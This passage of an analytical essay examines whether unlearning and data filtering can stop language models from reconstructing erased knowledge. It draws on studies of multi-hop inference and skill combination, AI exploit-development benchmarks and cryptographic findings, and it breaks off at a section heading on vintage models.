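An unlearning method can also block one kind of reasoning but not another. Qian and colleagues asked about erased facts directly and through six forms of inference. One form is a chain of facts. For example, to work out on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, a model must know that he was a citizen of France. Another form is a backward argument, which concludes that a premise is false because its consequence is false. One unlearning method cut Llama 3.1's accuracy by 63.5% on chains but by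 only 27.6% on backward arguments. After another method, accuracy on backward arguments was 43.9% higher than before unlearning. But indirect questions did not always reveal more than direct ones. Gradient ascent cut the same model's accuracy by 72.0% on direct questions and by 82.8% on chains.

Qian and colleagues' questions use the erased fact as an intermediate step. A correct answer suggests that the model still stores the fact and can use it without stating it, which is a failure of suppression. It doesn't show that the model derived the fact from other knowledge.

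Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can reveal erased information in those steps or reconstruct it there indirectly. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore sets a stricter goal for these models, which is to prevent both. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) scrambles the model's internal states when it reasons about erased material and adds separate training to protect its other reasoning. When *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested this method on models that also handle images, it severely damaged their general reasoning, and they often just repeated words like "wait".

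Even a perfect block inside the model would not stop someone from combining A and B outside it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* measured how much an outsider could infer. For each erased fact, the researchers collected related facts, up to three links away, that the unlearned model still affirmed with reasonable confidence. They gave these to a second model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the erased fact followed from the related facts alone. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of PhD students.

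In one case, a model no longer confidently affirmed that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the erased fact from these two, which is a good guess rather than a deduction, since a property company can hire different architects for different buildings.

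Once the researchers counted such inferences, the measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them. These percentages can mislead because some methods had hardly worked to begin with. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 is complete success. In one of the better results, where the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts stayed largely intact, effectiveness fell from 0.690 to 0.585, so the judge recovered some of what the method had erased, but far from all of it. The researchers also knew the target and used a database of real facts to decide what to ask the model, advantages an outsider might lack.

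### Whether a model makes the connection by itself

The judge had all the premises in front of it. A model whose premises are scattered through its weights has a harder task, and how well it does depends on whether it can write out its reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each fact perfectly.

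The models could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if they had learned one fact in pre-training. So the failure is partly due to the artificial way they learned the facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small network trained from scratch. The network could combine two facts if the second had already served as the second step in a training example, but not if it had seen the second fact only on its own, even though it knew both facts. Its lower layers identified the linking entity (Hay, in the example above), but its upper layers had mostly learned to output an answer that was already there rather than look up another fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar gap in models that learn to predict every token, as ordinary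 language models do. These models failed on almost all two-step questions whose linking entity had not appeared in a two-step training example.

Larger models have become much better at drawing inferences without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and had them answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

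The limits of silent inference matter less for rebuilding than they might seem to, because a user can let the model write out its steps. But with those limits, an erased fact doesn't automatically return when its premises remain, and something, usually a question, has to prompt the model to combine them.

### Hints scattered through the training data

The problem is harder for data filtering, because a filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave thousands that hint at it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training. They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between familiar cities and a place known only by a label such as "City 50337". Each distance narrows the place down to a rough circle on the globe, and several together identify it. All the familiar cities were more than 2,000 kilometres away,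 so no single distance was enough to identify the place.

After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. A model without this training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt and gave it no room to reason. The trained model therefore probably inferred the city during training, not when it answered. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

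The cities were easy in one respect, because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. A model that had never learned a dangerous fact would have nothing to attach the label to. In another task, which comes closer to real discovery, the model inferred simple arithmetic functions, including unusual ones such as x + 883, from individual pairs of inputs and outputs and wrote their definitions as code. It did poorly on more complicated functions.

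In later experiments on a related ability, cited in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained on choices that always favoured the risky option could sometimes describe themselves as risky when asked.

Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. They also made the task easier by training on thousands of statements about each city and little else. In ordinary training data, any hints would be lost among unrelated documents. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are a more realistic test. Their remaining training text must have contained many hints about the missing biology, yet the models scored no better than chance on the strictest questions. Those models were small by current standards, though, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that stronger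 models may recover more of the missing facts.

### Isolated facts and untidy subjects

Defenders of unlearning can reply that many facts are hard to infer from others. A person's birth year, for example, rarely follows from anything else a model knows, so few other facts need to be erased with it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent removed a single target fact without much damage to the rest. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, found that unlearning went worse for facts with many connections than for facts with few. This was true of every method they tried, with error scores up to 2.2 times as high for the well-connected facts.

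*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that whether a fact's connections protect it depends on the unlearning method. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily than isolated ones. This advantage shrank but survived after one method, which overrides a model's answers. After a form of gradient ascent, the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive. The paper attributes this reversal to such facts sharing parts of the network with many others on the forget list, so that each deletion damages those parts again. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding, because a method that destroys a well-connected fact still does a poor job if it also destroys facts the model should keep.

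A model can't infer an erased fact that doesn't follow from the facts that remain. Erasure therefore helps with private details and perhaps with some technical ones, but a developer first has to know which facts can't be inferred.

These results may also not carry over to much technical knowledge, because the tests used family relationships. Those are unusually easy to deduce from one another, since a few dozen rules connect them and most conclusions follow from one or two premises. In technical subjects, whether a process works can depend on exact quantities and conditions, and an engineer who knows the general principles may still have to run the experiment. Fewer facts would then follow strictly from others, which would make erasure easier. Wu and colleagues did find few derivable facts in real databases, but they blamed gaps in the data and the difficulty of checking what a model knows,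 so this is weak evidence that real knowledge is loosely connected.

Even when an erased fact doesn't strictly follow from the remaining ones, many weak clues may also point to it, and a developer can hardly list them all. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, even facts the model held with low confidence helped the judge, and unlearning looked more effective when the researchers left those facts out. Dahal and colleagues found that everyday associations, such as what an object is for, were harder to erase than encyclopedia facts.

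None of these benchmarks covers a technical field such as chemistry or engineering in depth. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to explicit facts, and Dahal and colleagues leave out reasoning across fields. A dangerous capability would usually require such reasoning, as well as skills that a list of facts would not contain.

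## Dangerous skills that come from general training

Skills are harder to erase than facts because, as Barez and colleagues pointed out, no identifiable set of examples produces them. A model that reads millions of ordinary programs may learn to spot mistakes in new ones, which helps both a program's owner and someone who wants to break in.

Dangerous skills that come from general training test the first two premises of the argument from competence, which are that a dangerous capability consists mostly of parts with harmless uses and that a useful model keeps those parts. A simple counting argument gives a general reason to expect that models can combine skills in new ways, and developers have measured the result in computer security.

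### More combinations than texts

Suppose a language model has learned 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor, doing a sum or noticing a contradiction. The number of ways to choose four of them is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

The product in the first bracket counts every ordered choice of four skills. It is divided by 24 because the order doesn't matter and any four skills can be arranged in 24 orders.

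A training set can illustrate only some of these combinations. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, or 5.5 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage illustrated a different combination, the text would cover about 13% of the total. Writers also tend to reuse familiar combinations, which reduces the coverage. But a passage that uses more than four skills illustrates several combinations at once, and the largest companies train on much more text, so the count alone doesn't show whether training text could cover most combinations of four skills. With larger combinations, the number soon outgrows any training set. The same 1,000 skills give about 8 trillion combinations of five and more than 1,000 trillion combinations of six. A model that can handle arbitrary combinations of that size has to generalise, because it can have seen only a small share of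 them.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why ordinary training might produce such a model. It starts from the scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, and links that loss to competence at basic skills. Roughly, a model predicts a text badly when it lacks a skill that the text requires. Most texts require several skills together, so the loss can't keep falling unless the model also gets better at combining skills. Arora and Goyal conclude that models become competent at combinations of skills at nearly the same scale as at the basic skills themselves. They call this "slingshot generalization" because it seems to exceed what the usual theories of learning allow. Their proof relies on a simplified statistical picture of text, so it makes the effect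 plausible but doesn't show that it occurs in any real model.

They and several colleagues then tested real models in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). They repeatedly drew a few skills at random from a list and asked a model to write a text that used them all. The random draw matters because a person choosing by hand would tend to pick skills that often occur together, and the model might have seen those combinations before. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. Yu and colleagues inferred from simple probability calculations that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen during training. This counts against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only stitch together pieces of text they have seen.

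None of this proves that a model can or can't handle a particular combination. A model that handled 99% of the 41 billion combinations of four would still fail on more than 400 million. We can't tell from the count which ones, so a dangerous capability could be among them.

The capability may also need a skill that the model lacks. Each of the 1,000 skills occurs in only 0.4% of the combinations of four, so a developer who erased one skill would block everything that depends on it and leave the other 99.6% of combinations intact. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous capability needed a skill that almost nothing else needs. Whether such skills exist depends on the field and can't be determined by counting combinations.

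Writing a paragraph is also more forgiving than most technical work. A paragraph with a slightly forced metaphor is still usable, but one wrong step can ruin a long procedure. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors.

### Computer security as a test case

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Researchers can directly measure how well a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities by testing it on copies of real programs in a closed environment. For biology and chemistry, they usually have to rely on harmless proxies such as the WMDP questions.

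In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that was better at most things than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill in that area probably comes from general improvements. The release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, adds that Anthropic intentionally avoided such training, as it had with Opus 4.8.

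Four of the tests in the system card allow a comparison with Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and with Mythos 5, a model with stronger security skills that Anthropic does not offer on its public chat site:

- OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built itself, has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without any hint and then take the attack as far as it can. The lowest grade is for a crash and the highest for taking control of the program.
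- ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The model gets the flaw and has to build the exploit.
- The Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in one version of the browser. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws behind them.
- CyScenarioBench, built by the firm Irregular, simulates attacks on whole networks, with many steps that depend on one another.

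| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a full exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from them. The counts of full exploits include repeated successes on the same flaw. Opus 5 has 99 on ExploitBench, which contains only 41 flaws.

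In about two months, Anthropic's Opus model doubled the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which it had any success, and went from almost no full exploits on ExploitBench to 99. Its gain on CyScenarioBench was much smaller. Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same family, produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and succeeded in only 3.3% of attempts on CyScenarioBench.

Anthropic also gave early versions of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and reproduces its findings word for word. The Institute reports that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview", the second of which was the first Mythos model, from April 2026. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average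 it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. Opus 5 did not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has done so, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. The Institute tested the model on simulated networks that nobody was defending, and gave it a starting point and a goal. The model might do considerably worse against an alert security team.

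### Where the strongest model's skill came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software either. They attribute its abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without help. On this account, the table compares models that were not explicitly trained to attack software, rather than a trained attacker and an untrained one that nearly caught up.

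Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's strongest model. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment as a test with 250 attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, a test with about 900 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours for each flaw, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 as intended and Mythos Preview exploited 157. The UK AI Security Institute's separate assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement over earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving fast.

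A model with such scores may be relying partly on memory. ExploitBench and the Firefox test use flaws that people have already found and fixed, and the training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that almost all of the model's successful runs on the Firefox test relied on the same two flaws. To score high on that test, a model needs to choose a good flaw and then repeat one of two exploits many times.

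But memory can't explain how Mythos Preview found many flaws in real software that nobody had reported. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another case resembles the combinations in the counting argument. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench, had privately discussed with another expert a plan for exploiting a particular flaw, and the two had dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, although Lee says there was no public information about this method. This is only one case, but it is hard to see how the model could have copied the plan.

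Mythos Preview's discoveries seem to be new uses of familiar knowledge rather than new kinds of attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that the model is as good as elite security researchers but did not find entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is about what one would expect from a model that is very good at combining skills. It is enough for the argument from competence, because an attacker rarely needs a new class of vulnerability when the old ones still work.

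A skilled model can also help users do things they lack the skill to do themselves. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers at Anthropic without formal security training who asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These were professional engineers at an AI company, so the example doesn't show how much a complete novice could do.

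### Does it help to leave the training out?

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short of it at exploiting them. The gap may exist because Anthropic deliberately left security practice out of Opus 5's training. If so, the decision did some good, because exploiting flaws is more dangerous than finding them. Cheng and colleagues point out that being able to show a flaw exists doesn't mean being able to do harm with it.

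Some evidence supports this reading. According to the system card, Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability, and sometimes ahead of it. On Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, it did better than every other model in Anthropic's comparison. If exploitation skill came from general competence alone, Opus 5 would probably be closer to Mythos 5 at exploitation too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its security tests.

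However, Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview or Opus 5 to exploit the Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Something other than explicit training must explain at least that difference, and model size is an obvious candidate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier system card, attributes Mythos Preview's unusually high general ability to its extra size. More time may also matter. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a similar commentary, that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six.

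Anthropic's two statements about training may not mean quite the same thing, though. A company can leave security skills out of its explicit aims for a model and still include some security problems among thousands of other programming tasks. It could say it "intentionally avoided" those problems only if it had looked for them and removed them. Mythos Preview may therefore have had more practice with security problems than Opus 5, and Mythos 5 may have had more still.

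Withholding practice may make a model a worse attacker, but it didn't make Opus 5 harmless. Even if it explains the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5 still achieved 75% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and 59% as many on Firefox. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model also has to find the flaw, the figure was only 31%, but the counts are small (4 against 13). Withholding practice would have had hardly any effect on the UK institute's simulated networks, perhaps because they contain the weaknesses found in careless organisations, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and may demand less of the skill in which Opus 5 was weaker.

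### The attempt to lower one skill

Anthropic has also experimented with reducing a model's cyber capabilities during training. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about a week after Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had tried to "differentially reduce" them, which presumably means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. Anthropic did not describe the method in the announcement.

Opus 4.7's system card rated its security skills as roughly similar to those of Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz, who reports the scores. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, both models scored 96%. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced full exploits in three of 250 attempts (1.2%) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8%). But Opus 4.7 had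 partial successes in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6.

These scores can be read as a modest success, though the tests could easily have missed a change. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, and if security skill normally rises with programming skill, something may have held it back. But on Cybench both models scored so near the top that there was little room for a difference. On CyberGym their scores differ by one point, while the score for Opus 4.6 alone had moved seven points in a week, from 67% in the Mythos Preview system card. Partial successes on Firefox doubled, which doesn't look like a reduction.

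To measure the effort's effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction, on both programming and security tests. It has published no such comparison. Any effect on the Opus line was short-lived. By the end of May, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits on the Firefox test, still without training on cyber tasks. It is unclear whether Anthropic repeated the reduction for that model.

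### What Opus 5 had already read

The same difficulty affects the main comparison. In a controlled ablation, researchers compare two models trained identically except for one ingredient. Rathi and Radford did something close to this with medical text. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, however, differ in many ways, and neither had security practice. The improvement from one to the other shows that a model can get much better without such practice. It doesn't show how good Opus 5 would have become with it, or which part of its ordinary training caused the improvement.

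Opus 5 also learned about security from its training data. Anthropic trained it on public text from the internet, other datasets and data generated by other models. The company describes general cleaning of this data, such as removing duplicates, but an ordinary web crawl contains plenty of security material. Programmers discuss vulnerabilities in manuals, bug reports, lecture notes and the messages that accompany code fixes. Training on this material teaches a model a great deal about attacks before anyone gives it a task.

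The word "deliberately" also leaves open the possibility of incidental practice. A model that practises repairing programs will fix some security flaws, whether or not anyone has labelled them that way. Anthropic has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this practice Opus 5 had.

So the case tests the effect of withholding practice, which is a weaker measure than data filtering and has little to do with unlearning. It supports the claim that general training can turn widely available knowledge into a dangerous skill. It does not show what would happen if a developer filtered out every document about security and then trained an equally capable model. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still lacked specialist biology knowledge, and a large model might likewise lack specialist security knowledge. But deciding which documents to filter out is much harder for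 software security than for virology.

### Why a good programmer knows how programs break

The programmer who writes a bank's login page and the colleague who reviews it both have to think of ways someone could get past it. Whoever repairs the page after a break-in has to understand what the intruder did. Because writing safe software requires this knowledge, Barez and colleagues warned that erasing it can damage safety.

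Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview much better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them. They expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software random input. When fuzzers spread, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for protecting open-source software. Even if defenders benefit more from AI too, this history gives no reason to think that the harmful use will disappear.

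Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 show how much knowledge defensive and offensive security work share. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, because Anthropic considers this a core part of developing secure software. Filters block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers receive, because attackers more often have only that form. A good deal of the expertise carries over from one search to the other. Anthropic uses the form of the program as a rough sign of whether the user is an attacker, though defenders may also have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

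In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorts requests into three groups by how often they are innocent. For some, such as developing computer worms, it expects innocent uses to be very rare. It calls searching for vulnerabilities "dual use", with frequent innocent uses, and developing exploits "high risk dual use". A security team may build an exploit, for example, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to need urgent repair. Filters and access controls can use these categories because they work on individual requests. Removing the knowledge from the model would take it away from defenders as well as attackers.

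Still, excellent programming evidently doesn't require all of Mythos 5's skill at exploitation. Opus 5 is excellent at programming and found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, but it was clearly worse at exploiting them. Most programmers never write an exploit, and most customers would hardly notice if a model were bad at it. A developer may therefore be able to leave out some practice in exploitation, the most dangerous step, without making the model much less useful, even though the earlier steps are too useful to remove. How much that would achieve depends on whether exploitation stays difficult as models improve, and it became much easier between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

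The remaining steps are also easier to learn in software than they would be in other fields, because a model can quickly test its guesses. Carlini and colleagues describe how a Claude model typically works on these tests. It reads the program, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and tries again if it was wrong. Automatic tools can confirm many kinds of flaw very reliably. When Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws to Mozilla, all of them were real. A model can often find out what it doesn't know about a program within minutes, at almost no cost and without help. In chemistry or biology, checking a guess may require a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, which a model can't replace with more reasoning.

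## Facts that must be found out and cannot be reasoned out

Some facts can't be worked out from what a model knows until somebody makes an observation. This limits the third premise of the argument from competence, which is that a competent reasoner can recombine whatever erasure leaves behind. Around 1850, surveyors in British India measured angles to the summit of Mount Everest from more than 150 kilometres away and used trigonometry to calculate its height. Anyone with a textbook could have done the trigonometry, but only after someone had measured the angles.

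The deductive closure Ω, which earlier described family relationships, expresses the difference:

h ∉ Ω(K, R), but h ∈ Ω(K ∪ {m}, R)

The surveyors could derive the height h from their prior knowledge K and their rules of inference R only after someone added the new measurements m to K.

The strongest reply to the third premise is that better reasoning won't restore a capability that depends on an erased measurement, if that measurement can't be inferred from anything else.

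### Guessing a missing number

A model may still be able to estimate a measurement that it can't deduce. Hexane, heptane and octane are liquids in petrol whose molecules have chains of six, seven and eight carbon atoms. Hexane boils at 69 °C and octane at 126 °C. Someone who had never seen heptane's boiling point could guess the midpoint, 97.5 °C, which is very close to the actual figure of 98 °C. The same guess fails for melting points. Hexane melts at −95 °C and octane at −57 °C, so the midpoint is −76 °C, but heptane melts at −91 °C.

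Erasing a single figure from a regular series therefore achieves little. An irregular figure is harder to work out, but a chemist who knew the melting points of ten such liquids would notice that odd and even chains behave differently and make a better guess. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents on their topic, which also removed most of the neighbouring facts. Whether an estimate is good enough also depends on the task, because an error of 15 degrees may ruin one task but not matter for another.

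### From mathematics to biology

Fields differ in how much people can work out by reasoning alone. In mathematics, reasoning is enough, since theorems follow from axioms and nobody has to measure anything. It is nearly enough in cryptography, the design of methods for keeping data private. Designers usually publish their algorithms in full for experts to try to break, so anyone looking for a weakness already has the facts they need.

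AI models have found such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind and a US standard since 2001. Neither attack affected any system in use.

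Outsiders can check some of these results without a laboratory. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

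On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

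Erasing knowledge from a model could do little about weaknesses like these. Programmers need a cipher's description to use it, and the weakness follows from the description. The companies have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods, but they point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could as well, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones. The lasting remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography, which both companies plan to do in their own systems by mid-2027.

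Even in cryptography, some facts cannot be reasoned out. A good encryption key is a random number, so someone who understands a sound cipher perfectly still has to guess the key or steal it. Facts that can be derived in principle may still be hard to derive. A weakness that follows from a cipher's published description, for example, may take decades to find.

Software depends more on observation, because reasoning alone cannot fully predict how a program will behave on a particular computer. But the security tests showed that a model can make that observation itself by running the program.

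Biologists mostly have to find facts by experiment, because the effect of a small change in a living cell depends on thousands of interactions that nobody can calculate from the laws of physics. Some of the WMDP biology questions ask what researchers observed in a particular study. Nobody can work out those answers from general principles, which may be one reason the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored so poorly. But models that small might also have failed to work out answers that do follow from general biology.

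Genome models, which learn to predict DNA sequences much as language models predict text, offer a more direct case. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for its model Evo 2. The model did poorly on those viruses, even though it had seen DNA from all the main branches of life. Other researchers later found that further training on the missing kind of data restored at least part of the ability, so the model relearned it from new data rather than reasoning it out from what it already knew.

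### Erasing a discovery and asking for it again

Most of this evidence is indirect. A direct test of the third premise would be to remove a known result from a model and check whether the model can find it again. Robert Yang proposes such a test in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), mainly to settle whether language models create knowledge or only remix it.

The procedure starts with a target T, such as a theorem. Researchers identify its "forget-closure", which is every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that lead to it and the chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. They make the model unlearn all of this and check that none of it has survived. Then they give the model basic axioms and tools, ask it to derive T, and check the result with a proof-checking program or hidden test cases. In one of Yang's examples, T is a well-known fast method for finding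 a word in a long text. A model that had forgotten the method and every explanation of it would have to reinvent it and write a program that passes the tests.

Yang's position paper reports no experiment, and its design leaves open how much to erase. In mathematics the axioms imply every theorem, so erasing everything that implies T would mean erasing the axioms too. Yang keeps the axioms and removes the steps between them and T, which means somebody has to decide where those steps begin. Removing only the last step leaves the model a short inference like the one about Ben's father, while removing a century of intermediate results leaves it a research problem. Wu and colleagues wanted an erased fact to be impossible to deduce, whereas Yang needs it to remain deducible through many steps.

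The test also needs an unlearning method that actually removes knowledge, and most don't. If traces of T survive, recall will look like discovery. If the unlearning damages the model's reasoning, a model that was competent will look incapable. Yang includes checks for both problems, but surviving traces are hard to rule out. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes one way to look for them, using two sets of differently worded questions about the same scientific claims. Researchers make the model unlearn one set and test it on the other. If the model still answers, the unlearning removed only a particular wording of the claim.

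In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to solve them. This avoids unlearning and is much easier, but the models were still trained on text about the discoveries and may recognise them despite the rewording.

### Models that have read only old books

A model can't have memorized a discovery that people made after its training data ends. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have built similar "vintage" models. These are the closest thing to a natural experiment in data filtering, because their training data excludes all later knowledge.

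Telling a modern model to pretend it lives in the past is no substitute for training one from scratch on period text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompting produces convincing period text, and it warns that knowledge from pre-training leaks into models fine-tuned on old documents. It describes training from scratch as the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism".

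Later projects have shown that the guarantee is hard to keep. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Later facts can get into such a collection when a scanned book carries the wrong date or an old text comes with a modern introduction or footnotes. The researchers built a classifier to find these documents, but an earlier version of the model still picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern software for turning scans into text also sometimes inserts modern facts.

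Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further in *A Language Model from 1913*, training the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the scans. To keep out a modern assistant's vocabulary, they taught the model to follow instructions using answers made up almost entirely of words from a single historical passage. They still consider leakage difficult to eliminate completely.

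To find out what had got through, both groups measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised their models:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

The loss is calculated as in training, and a byte is roughly one letter. A value of 1 means that the model gave each letter a probability of one half on average. Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The vintage models had a higher loss on events after their cutoff, while a modern model showed no such change. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events and found that the loss rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. These averages show that the cutoff is real, but a model could have learned a few crucial later facts without changing the averages much.

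A cutoff can also remove more than its date implies. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model on year-by-year chronicles and found that descriptions of events became harder for the model to predict well before its 1840 cutoff. The court chronicles in its training data stop in 1820, because officials did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. TypewriterLM may have a similar gap, since most of its text dates from 1800 to 1900. A model meant to take the next step in physics from 1911 may have been trained on very little physics from the ten years before.

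### What the old-text models could find

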